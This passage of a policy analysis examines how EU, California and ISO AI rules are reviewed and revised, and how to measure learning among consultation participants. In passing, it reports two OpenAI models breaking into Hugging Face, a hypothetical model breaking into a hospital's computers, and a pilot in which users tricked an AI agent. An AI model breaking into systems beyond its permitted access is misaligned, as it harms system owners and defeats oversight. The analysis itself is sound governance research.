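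A recent change to the AI Act shows another drawback of revising rules after adoption. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's duties for many high-risk AI systems would have begun. It postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies that had prepared early had spent money sooner than they needed to, and may prepare later next time. The delay also left officials with less to learn from. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARLA* that the evidence those duties would have produced does not yet exist in mature form. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that providers of general-purpose models got no such delay.

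These costs are a reason to limit what can change between full reviews, but not to fix a standard permanently. Drafters could still make brief updates to numbers and tests if companies got several months' notice of each one. They could also keep a separate emergency procedure for serious incidents, with any emergency change expiring unless the next full review confirms it.

### The EU code's review clause

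Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", but the article sets no date. According to the Commission's FAQ, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may arrange formal updates in response to new technology, changes in the risks, or experience with the Act. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027.

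That is a long wait if the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, as estimated. It also ends close to when the code may start to lose its purpose, because the code only fills in until formal European standards arrive. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu expects those standards in August 2027 or later. The reviewers may have to decide how much effort to put into a text that standards will eventually replace, though European standards have often been late.

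The AI Office has promised to review the code but not to revise it. If it does update the text, it will send signatories the new version and invite them to sign again. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but every formal update gives companies that disliked the original terms another occasion to leave. This gives the AI Office a good reason to avoid formal updates. The FAQ says the AI Office may also issue guidance to clarify the code's concepts, and guidance needs no new signatures.

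For updates, the FAQ mentions only a possible "streamlined process" and no public comment round. A quick process would suit a corrected test or a new technical reference. But if the AI Office used it to reopen one of the code's most contested questions, such as when a company needs outside assessors, most of the people who debated that question would have no part in the decision.

### A number that officials can change

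By contrast, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the delegated act within three months, or six if they extend the period.

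The procedure is quick in principle, but officials have to decide to use it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

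The Digital Omnibus, by contrast, needed the agreement of the Parliament and the governments, and still became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it. The legal route seems to have mattered less than how many people wanted the change. With the Omnibus, governments and companies faced a deadline they disliked. A change to the threshold would please some companies and annoy others, and nothing in particular happens if the Commission waits another month.

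The same internal note gave low priority to secondary legislation on the criteria for systemic risk. In Hall's terms, the Commission planned to consider a first-order change, adjusting the compute threshold, and to postpone a possible second-order change to the criteria. This is understandable, since a threshold is easier to change. But if training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger, the criteria need attention more than the threshold does.

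### The Signatory Taskforce

In early 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies prepare for enforcement (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). The AI Office chairs the taskforce, and its members come from companies that have signed the code. The taskforce's stated purpose is to help these companies apply the code coherently.

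The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered three subjects, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*:

- **Monitoring after release.** The AI Office discussed how information on the way people use a model, and how the model behaves, could supplement the tests done before release.
- **Marginal-risk clauses.** Some safety frameworks let a company change its approach to safety if competitors release increasingly capable models that may be unsafe. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.
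- **Web crawlers.** Signatories must publish information about the programs they use to collect web pages and how those programs respect copyright holders' wishes. They must also offer automatic notices when the information changes.

An article on the German site Digital Magazin presented these points as new obligations, but the crawler measure had been in the copyright chapter since July 2025. On monitoring, the article reports the AI Office as saying that analysis of real use *can* be part of the work, which is weaker than a duty.

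But the article is right that companies will take note when the AI Office explains how it interprets a measure, because the Office supervises them. Digital Magazin expects smaller providers to struggle most, because they rarely have separate teams for monitoring and copyright.

The published summary gives the AI Office's views but not the companies'. A reader cannot tell whether a company changed an official's mind by describing a problem with monitoring, or whether everyone just listened to a presentation. The AI Office could easily fix this by listing the questions raised, without naming the members who raised them, and what it now intends to do about each.

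### Learning from supervision

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI Round-Up*, a law firm publication by Wright (2026), gives the same date, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

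One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. In the other, companies were asked how they complied with copyright rules and told to supply summaries of their training data. Mondaq reports that this second set alone went to more than 30 companies, which had neither published such summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives more than 30 as the total for both sets. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the recipients included Chinese companies, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. Receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

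Companies' answers to a regulator's questions have two advantages over consultation comments when a standard is being revised. The regulator picks the questions, so it can compare companies. If ten providers interpret the same measure in four different ways, its wording probably needs work. Companies also risk a fine for giving incorrect or misleading information, whereas a consultation respondent can exaggerate the cost of a test without penalty.

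One drawback of threatening fines is that lawyers will write the companies' answers. A company is unlikely to volunteer that one of its tests doesn't work, or that it follows a measure it considers useless. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the approach before August as very cooperative, and some of those conversations may have been franker. US aviation deals with a similar problem partly by separating crash investigators from the people who write and enforce the rules. In the EU, the AI Office does both jobs for general-purpose models.

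It also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, barely one for each company that received a request. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission, but its members are not inspectors.

Supervision also depends on officials learning of incidents. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. These should bring in information that providers would rather not share, but officials will need time to read it.

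### Interpreting Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter deals with who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU's Publications Office released on 28 October, examines how providers should interpret the commitment and what they should do first.

The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. This measure requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The other two measures cover resources and a healthy attitude to risk among staff. The report interprets each measure by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical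 industries. Its recommendations include a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

A company that does not know whether its chief scientist can both own a risk and provide assurance about it needs this kind of help, which is better than waiting until 2027 for the drafters to rewrite the measure.

But a checklist can also change a standard without anyone revising it. Suppose it recommends something that is not in the code, such as having the person who provides assurance report directly to the board, because banks do it that way. If supervisors start to expect this, signatories face a new requirement that they never signed and that outsiders had no chance to comment on. The catalogue entry lists the Commission's digital directorate as the author but does not specify whether the AI Office will judge companies by the checklist.

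Regulators can prevent most of this confusion by stating on the first page whether a company may meet the commitment in another way. They should also keep a public list of every interpretation issued since the last review. Reviewers could then decide which interpretations belong in the text, and outsiders could read one document instead of two years of meeting summaries.

### Who takes part now

Small businesses, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations contributed to drafting the code, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Although their access was unequal, they had a formal role in the drafting, whereas most of them have no seat on the Taskforce.

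The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers are not on the list. The Taskforce therefore excludes the companies with the strongest objections to the code, as well as the code's critics in civil society. Officials can send the information requests to providers that never signed, but those providers would only be answering questions, not discussing what a measure should mean.

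Some meetings can reasonably include only the companies. A musician, for example, has little to add on how to detect misuse of a model from its usage records. But the July meeting also covered how companies should inform rightsholders about crawlers, and rightsholders, who will have to use those notices, are not members. Another topic was when a company may relax its safety approach because a competitor has been careless, which is largely a question of how much risk the public should bear.

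Outsiders have other, narrower channels. Anyone can submit a complaint, though complaints concern suspected breaches rather than bad rules. The Commission also has an Advisory Forum, with permanent seats for the EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and three standards bodies. The AI Office may invite other stakeholders as observers, according to the European Commission. The Forum advises on the whole AI Act, so it has to divide its attention between general-purpose models and the Act's other subjects.

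The simplest improvement would be to publish the Taskforce's agenda a month ahead and invite short written evidence on each item. The AI Office could also hold one open meeting a year on the interpretations it has given.

### Two accounts of how experience should travel

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues first published *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* in January 2026, and *MARLA* followed in September. Both papers address how a lesson learned inside one company could change the rules under the AI Act. They share some authors at a Luxembourg research institute, and *MARLA* also has an author at the AI Office, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

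In the sociologist James Coleman's "bathtub" diagram, society puts pressure on individuals (down one side), the individuals react and influence one another (along the bottom), and their combined behaviour changes society (up the other side). Deckenbrunnen and colleagues' version has the European Commission at the top and companies at the bottom. The law pushes companies to change how they build and test AI, and the difficulties they have provide evidence about the law.

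One company's difficulty is not enough evidence to change a regulation, so a middle layer has to collect evidence and translate it for those who can revise the rules. They place most official bodies in this layer and sort them by function: enforcing rules, advising companies, advising the Commission, and writing standards. The AI Office appears in all four groups, so for general-purpose models it helps to write the code, explains it, enforces it and reports on how well it works. The office is well placed to learn from this work, but it also has the most to lose by reporting that the code has failed.

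Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also explain why the middle layer's job is hard. Engineers see an AI system as something to build, while lawyers see it as something to assess. They need shared documents and tools that both can use and change while they negotiate what a requirement such as "robustness" means. Regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops a system with guidance from an authority, could provide these. When the sandbox ends, the two sides write a joint report that others can learn from.

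The paper is conceptual. It analyses two software frameworks proposed in other work but does not test whether either helps anyone learn. Its practical evidence comes from earlier workshops, including one project in which more than 50 companies tried out draft requirements and found some unclear. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues doubt that such workshops could work on a large scale.

*MARLA* sets out five stages: mapping a legal requirement onto something testable, assessing the system, reporting the results, learning from many reports together, and adapting the rules or practices. Buscemi and colleagues tried parts of this process in two pilots.

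In the first, they tested a Luxembourg bank's chatbot for bias. Customer service staff helped expand the list of groups to check from seven to eleven and wrote more than 100 test questions in three languages. The tests found no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter sometimes refused a request about one group while allowing a similar request about another. The bank decided to adjust the filter. Nothing in the AI Act required it to tell anyone, so other banks with similar filters would not have found out.

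The second pilot involved an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess risks to personal data. Tests showed that users could trick the agent and that its performance varied between languages. The company added safeguards. The start-up had to pay all the computing costs, which limited how much testing it could do. If that is common, evidence from sandboxes will mostly reflect companies that can afford long tests.

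| Step | What Buscemi and colleagues have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Within one company | A pilot with a bank, which agreed to change its chatbot | Sharing the result with other companies |
| From a company to a national authority | A pilot with a start-up, with the project's legal experts standing in for the authority | The same exchange with a real authority |
| From a national authority to the AI Office | Nothing yet | Passing on the finding about computing costs |
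| From the AI Office to a changed rule | Nothing yet | New guidance, codes or laws based on many such reports |

Buscemi and colleagues say the pilots show only that their scheme can describe such cases. To find out whether it improves the result, they would need to compare similar projects with and without it. They also cite a review of ten years of sandboxes in financial regulation, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms led to improvements in the wider regulatory system. This is a reason to expect the upper steps to be harder than the lower ones.

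The scheme relies on national authorities to collect lessons from companies, but frontier AI lacks this layer because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the scientific panel might partly fill the gap, since it can formally alert the AI Office to risks, though nobody has tested this. The shorter route could be an advantage, because lessons can get lost each time they are passed on. But it also removes the national authorities, which might notice a pattern that the AI Office had overlooked or preferred to ignore.

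### Review duties in California and at ISO

Other standards divide the work of looking and the power of changing in different ways:

| Text | Who reviews it | How often | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | At least every two years | The AI Office can arrange an update, which binds only those who sign it |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission | When it judges this necessary | The Commission, unless the Parliament or governments object |
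| Definitions in California's SB 53 | The state's Department of Technology | Every year | The state legislature |
| ISO standard | National standards bodies | At least every five years | The same bodies, by vote |

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to assess new evidence and recommend whether the legislature should update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. The department must take account of views from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training a model if the law will apply to them, which preserves some certainty for developers even if the definitions change often. The department can only recommend changes, so if the legislature is busy or divided, the threshold of 10^26 operations will stay where it is even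 when there is good evidence for changing it.

At ISO, national bodies vote at each review on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. Because a replacement also takes time to write, an outdated requirement could last six and a half to eight years unless somebody asks for an earlier revision. That might be acceptable for the settled questions that Roberts and Ziosi would leave to ISO, but not for a list of dangerous capabilities to test for. Unlike the other procedures, ISO's lets members vote to withdraw a standard that is no longer useful.

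California must conduct a review every year but has no quick way to act on the results. The Commission can amend its threshold quickly, but no deadline requires it to consider doing so. A drafter could combine annual review with a quick amendment power by requiring the regulator to publish an assessment every year and then either amend the threshold or explain why it has not.

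## Judging whether participants learned

Because a text alone cannot show whether anyone learned, an evaluator needs evidence about people as well as about drafts.

### Five explanations for one change

In the invented example, the drafters could have added repeat tests after changes of tools for at least five reasons, and each predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | In the invented example | What to expect if it is right |
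|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The university's measurements convinced the drafters | They can explain the measurements, and they hold the same view when nothing depends on it |
| Bargaining | Developers accepted repeat tests to avoid outside audits | Two unrelated clauses change together, and if one concession falls through, so does the other |
| Political pressure | A minister wanted a tougher rule | The change follows the minister's intervention, and perhaps no respondent had asked for it |
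| New facts about AI | A model became far more dangerous once customers connected it to new tools | People who took no part change their minds at the same time |
| Different participants | Firms that opposed repeat tests stopped responding | The average answer moves, but people who responded in both rounds answer as they did before |

Several of these can be true at once. If a newly connected model broke into a hospital's computers, the news might persuade the drafters, alarm the minister and make developers more willing to bargain.

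Persuasion is the hardest to establish, because drafters who gave in to pressure can still repeat a good argument. One check is whether they also apply the new belief where it is inconvenient. Drafters who believe that a model's ability rises after release should also worry about other clauses that rely on old test results. If they mention the measurements only in the clause that the minister wanted changed, the measurements probably didn't persuade them.

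### Comparing drafts

The easiest method is to compare successive drafts. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) compares all four versions of the EU code and concludes that the drafters made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months of drafting.

Even a simple comparison involves judgment. Torchio and Goodger list "adequacy assessments" among the things the final text removed. The second draft required companies to check every six months that their safety frameworks were adequate and that they were following them. But the final safety chapter requires such a check at least once a year, so another reader might say the duty was weakened rather than removed.

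Comparing drafts also misses what happened before the first one. Yackee (2019), a review of research on how US agencies make rules, describes studies of private conversations between lobbyists and officials before an agency publishes a proposal. These conversations seem to help get some ideas into the proposal and keep others out. A clause that a company blocked at that stage does not appear in any draft.

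A late change can mislead in the opposite way, because someone who compares only the proposed rule with the final one might credit the change to the public comments. US agencies must send many of their rules to a White House office for review after the public has commented. Between 2005 and 2011, the content of rules that interest groups lobbied on during this review changed by 18% on average, according to Yackee. The EU code has a similar gap between its third draft and its final text.

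### Matching requests to changes

A better method starts from the comments. Two people separately split each submission into requests and record who made each one, the reason given, and whether it would make the rule stricter or looser. They do this before they see the revised text, because otherwise they may notice mainly the requests that succeeded. Then they mark each request as granted, partly granted or refused.

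Researchers have used versions of this method to study US rules for years. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as they made up a larger share of the commenters.

Later studies mostly point the same way, with some qualifications:

- Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules under White House review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.
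- Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US law on financial regulation. Agencies were more likely to reuse wording from wealthier organisations. Technical and legal expertise explained much of this advantage, while political donations did not seem to explain much. Organisations with more members did no better.
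- Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* split the comments on 12 major rules into 708 separate issues. It found that agencies respond more than cynics suppose, but far less than the founders of the comment process had hoped.

Yackee describes a study of 36 transport rules in which businesses took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules without dominating the process. Comments from state and local officials may have helped keep businesses from dominating, because they gave the agencies another source of information.

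Carpenter and colleagues looked for reused wording in the preamble, where an agency explains its rule, rather than in the rule itself. An agency may repeat a company's argument there to reject it. They also cite an earlier study of thousands of comments on rules from the US financial markets regulator. That study found no link between an organisation's resources and its success in getting changes.

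Counting successful requests can make drafters seem to favour one group when they don't. Suppose companies make 80 of 100 requests, and the drafters grant a quarter of all requests regardless of who made them. Companies will then account for 20 of the 25 changes. The evaluator should instead compare success rates, which are equal here. Companies often do send most of the detailed comments, as they did in 90 US rulemakings on toxic substances, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Equal success rates do not make the result fair, though, if other groups could not afford to comment.

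None of these studies measures learning. US courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored important comments, so officials have a reason to respond even when a comment has not convinced them. The drafters of a voluntary code face less of that pressure, but they need companies to sign.

Yackee reports that US agencies respond less to interest groups when the law gives the agencies clear instructions, which suggests that influence is more likely where the law is vague. The AI Act gave the code's drafters little protection from such influence, because its provisions on general-purpose AI are relatively vague, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out.

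Some matching is already possible for the code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticises the second draft in detail. Here is how three of its requests turned out:

| Request | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the target for engineers' hours | The drafters dropped all numerical targets in the third draft | Granted |
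| Drop the six-monthly adequacy assessments | A yearly check remains in the final text | Partly granted |
| Do not require companies to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access | Evaluators get free access to the most capable versions, according to Torchio and Goodger | Refused |

On this evidence, industry was neither ignored nor in control, but three requests from one paper are a very small sample. Other respondents may also have asked for the first two changes.

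### Following one organisation through the rounds

An evaluator who follows the same respondent over time can see whether its position changed, which matching alone does not show. The CCIA, a technology industry association, is a convenient example because it published its views throughout. Before drafting began, it commissioned a paper arguing that providers should have the leading role. Early in the process, it used its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, to call for developers to be better represented and for more time between drafts.

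After the third draft, the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* still objected that the code went beyond the AI Act. It complained, for example, that legislators had already rejected compulsory outside assessment. But it welcomed in principle two new concepts concerning safe models and models derived from them.

A trade association may have learned something even when its position looks fixed apart from small adjustments, because it speaks for its members and has little to gain from announcing that a critic persuaded it. A dropped objection is often better evidence of learning than a public change of mind. If a company calls a test impossible in November, somebody publishes a cheap way to run it in December, and the company complains only about the deadline in January, the company has probably learned something.

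The blog also argued that comparing drafts is irrelevant, because the only proper benchmark is the AI Act. That benchmark is reasonable for judging whether the code exceeds the law. It does not help in judging whether participants learned, since a code can follow the Act exactly without anyone having learned anything.

### Interviews

Drafters can explain in an interview which options they rejected and why. If a drafter changed position, the interviewer can also test whether they were persuaded by asking what would change their mind back. Someone who accepted an argument can usually say what evidence would undermine it, whereas someone who changed position in exchange for a concession will talk about what the other side would have to give up.

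People also remember themselves as more reasonable than they were. Drafters have an incentive to say that arguments persuaded them, while campaigners have an incentive to credit lobbying. Interviewers should therefore talk to people on both sides of a dispute and check their accounts against dated notes. Meeting transcripts are better still. In *Analyzing stakeholders' workshop dialogue for evidence of social learning*, Bentley Brymer, Wulfhorst and Brunson (2018) looked for signs of learning in what participants said during workshops.

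Interviews can also test whether learning spread beyond the participants, which Reed and colleagues require before they call it social learning. Six months after a workshop, the evaluator could ask colleagues of an engineer who attended, but who were not there themselves, how a model's ability changes after release. The learning has spread if they give the new answer from the workshop and can say whom they heard it from.

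### Surveys with a comparison group

The strongest method is to ask people the same questions before and after a consultation, and to ask similar people who did not take part as well. In this invented example, both groups rate their support for repeat testing from 1 to 5:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
| Non-participants | 2.9 | 3.3 | +0.4 |
| Difference | | | 0.2 |

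An organiser who surveyed only the participants would report a rise of 0.6. But non-participants rose by 0.4, perhaps because everyone read about the same accident, so only 0.2 can be credited to taking part:

(3.4 − 2.8) − (3.3 − 2.9) = 0.2

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the consultation. That may be wrong, because people who volunteer for a consultation probably follow AI news more closely. A lottery would solve the problem. If 200 people apply for 100 workshop places, the organiser can draw the names at random and survey the other 100 as well.

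Social learning can also make a consultation look less successful than it was. If participants convince colleagues who are in the comparison group, both groups improve and the difference between them shrinks. Choosing the comparison group from organisations that sent no participants reduces this problem.

The effect may also be too small to detect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, a survey needs roughly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. The EU received 336 submissions on its second draft, so a difference this small would be hard to detect even in a very large AI consultation.

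Questions about understanding are a better measure of learning than questions about support, since people can support a clause because they got something in return. The organiser could show respondents a new case, such as a model that has just gained access to a company's email, and ask what they would test and why. Their answers may also change more than their support does, which would make the effect easier to detect.

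A comparison group would have helped with the eight-week debate on AI risk, in which some participants changed their forecasts because of outside events. Nobody appears to have published a study that measures learning this way in the drafting of an AI standard, though agencies may have unreleased evaluations. Ojanen and colleagues came fairly close with their two-round study of European AI governance, but they did not aim to track changes of mind.

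### What environmental researchers found

Researchers on environmental policy have been trying to measure learning for longer. In *A critical review of the theory and application of social learning*, Muro and Jeffrey (2008) found that participatory projects had mixed results and that researchers had trouble measuring social learning, whether they treated it as a process or as a result.

*Learning our way out of environmental policy problems* (Gerlak, Heikkila and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 163 articles published between 2004 and 2014. Only 42% defined learning, and few measured it directly. Researchers often measured something they expected to accompany it, such as an organisation's capacity to adapt. Many articles assumed that learning changed policy, but few demonstrated it, and the reviewers could not reliably agree on which ones had.

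One team that Gerlak and colleagues describe tested people before and after a simulation of European climate policy, looking separately for changes in what they knew, what they valued and how they related to one another. A consultation on AI standards could do the same. Engineers and campaigners might come to trust each other without agreeing on any new fact, and a single question about support would not detect that.

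*Time to Talk?* (Muro and Jeffrey, 2012) surveyed members of two kinds of water-planning group. In northern Germany, 34 working groups of about ten people met every month or two and could amend planning documents. In Ireland, councils of 24 to 48 people met about four times a year, mainly for presentations and discussion. Participants in the two systems learned to different degrees, and Muro and Jeffrey concluded that how organisers arrange the discussion matters.

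The groups also differed in country, size and task, so the survey cannot show which difference was responsible. Only three of the seven Irish councils took part. Muro and Jeffrey deliberately studied change in individuals, so their results do not show whether the learning spread.

They also cite a review of 30 public participation projects, some of which reduced conflict while others made relations worse. These mixed results are a good reason not to treat participation as proof of learning, a habit that Reed and colleagues criticise. Reed and colleagues add that many studies fail to separate a project's effect from other ways people might have learned, a problem that a comparison group is meant to fix.

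### Two readings of the EU code

People who followed the EU code disagree about whether argument improved it or pressure weakened it.

One sign that argument shaped the text is that some changes favored companies and others went against their wishes. CSIS pointed out that in the second draft, the drafters reassured companies that reporting an incident would not count as admitting wrongdoing. In the same draft, they asked companies for much more detail about their training data, including how they had acquired the rights to it. The drafters also weakened outside assessment and then restored it despite strong industry opposition. They gave reasons that others could check, as when they stopped asking for forecasts that respondents said nobody could make reliably.

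The final code also removed the two-tier hierarchy of risks, as its critics had wanted. Torchio and Goodger welcome this change and the new duty to look systematically for other risks. They criticise the late concessions but judge that the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully and that the final code is an acceptable compromise. It would be hard to explain why outside assessment survived if companies had simply dictated the text.

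The argument that pressure shaped the final text rests on timing. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups said the process became much less transparent around the third draft. They also count protection for whistleblowers among the losses in the final text. By then, participants could no longer comment. The US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code (Euronews, 2025), and companies were threatening not to sign.

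Nemitz and Oueslati add that companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply with it. Google once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from its search results, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. On this view, drafters who accepted companies' claims that a measure was impractical may have been too easily convinced. Nor does the pressure reading fail because outside assessment survived, since companies may have accepted it in return for something else.

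Pressure came from more than one side. STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that Spain and other governments wanted a comprehensive revision and that rightsholders objected strongly to the third draft. The last revision was also the longest, so we would expect many changes in it whatever the explanation. Torchio and Goodger are also not fully independent sources on access, because they rely partly on Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation and thank experts from two advocacy groups for contributing.

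The first two revisions look more like responses to argument than to pressure, because the changes went both ways and the drafters gave specific reasons for many of them. The final revision looks more like a response to pressure, though the evidence is circumstantial. Both interpretations concern only the people who controlled the text, so they don't show whether the hundreds of other participants learned anything.

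### What the Commission's files could settle

In December 2025, Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying participation in EU policymaking, asked the Commission for documents about the drafting of the code. The correspondence is public on AsktheEU, a website for such requests. After missing its extended deadline, the Commission asked Carvalho in February 2026 to narrow the request to 15 documents. Carvalho replied that this limit had no specific basis in EU law and would leave too little to analyse.

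The reply gives approximate numbers for the documents that Carvalho still wanted, based on a list from the Commission:

| Type of document | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions before drafting | 427 |
| Feedback forms on the first draft | 354 |
| Feedback forms on the second draft | 229 general, 150 from Working Group 2 |
| Feedback forms on the third draft | 158 general, 107 from Working Group 2 |
| Minutes of workshops | 5 |
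| Reports on the process, with the contract | 8 |

There were 998 feedback forms alone. The Commission later sent three messages with a total of 17 attachments, though one attachment can contain many forms.

Between the second draft and the third, the number of general forms fell by 31%, and the number from Working Group 2, which dealt with risk assessment, fell by 29%. Respondents also had eight fewer days to reply to the third draft. If those who stopped responding were mostly critics or small organisations, that alone could have changed the feedback. An evaluator could check this by linking each organisation's forms across the rounds.

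If researchers had all the forms, they could match requests to changes on a large scale and compare success rates for companies, academics and campaigners. For now, they must rely on the few respondents who published their comments, such as Bryson (2025) in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act*. The workshop minutes might show whether a company made its argument before a change or only afterward.

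The forms would help least with the last revision, which is the most disputed. To judge that revision, an evaluator would need the versions written between March and July 2025, a list of who saw each one, and notes of the private meetings. Even with these, it is too late for the strongest test, because nobody asked participants the same questions before and after.

### California and NIST

Two of the five explanations are less likely for the California report than for the EU code. There was little reason to bargain over the report's principles, because they were not binding and nobody had to sign them. A change in who responded cannot explain the revisions, because there was only one round of comments. Political pressure is possible, since the governor had commissioned the report, but the published account contains no sign of it.

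That leaves persuasion and new facts about AI, and the authors credited both feedback and rapid change in the field. The added emphasis on purposeful disclosure is decent evidence that comments influenced the text, but weaker evidence that the authors changed their minds, because they may have agreed all along and only stated their view more clearly. The report contains no evidence about learning among the respondents, who sent their comments separately and saw only a summary of the others' comments.

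NIST is the easiest of the three for outsiders to study, because it publishes the comments from some of its consultations. But an evaluator also needs a later draft on the same subject, so the documentation draft will be the best candidate once NIST revises it in response to comments.

### Records to keep from the first round

Most of these records cost little if the organiser starts early:

- **Answers from before the first draft.** Ask participants and a comparison group a few questions about how models behave and why they hold their views. Nobody can collect these answers later.
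- **One code for each respondent.** Use the same code in every round, as for a Delphi panel.
- **A log of decisions.** For each request, record the decision, the reason and the date before the next draft appears. Reasons that drafters write down at the time are more credible than ones they remember a year later.
- **Every version of the text, with its readers.** Include versions that went only to officials or to a few companies.
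- **Notes of every meeting.** Cover private meetings with companies and governments as well as workshops, and record the main claims and any offers.
- **A diary of outside events.** Note major model releases, accidents and political interventions, so that an evaluator can compare their dates with the changes in the text.
- **Permission to use the material.** Ask respondents at the start whether researchers may read their comments and contact them again in six months.
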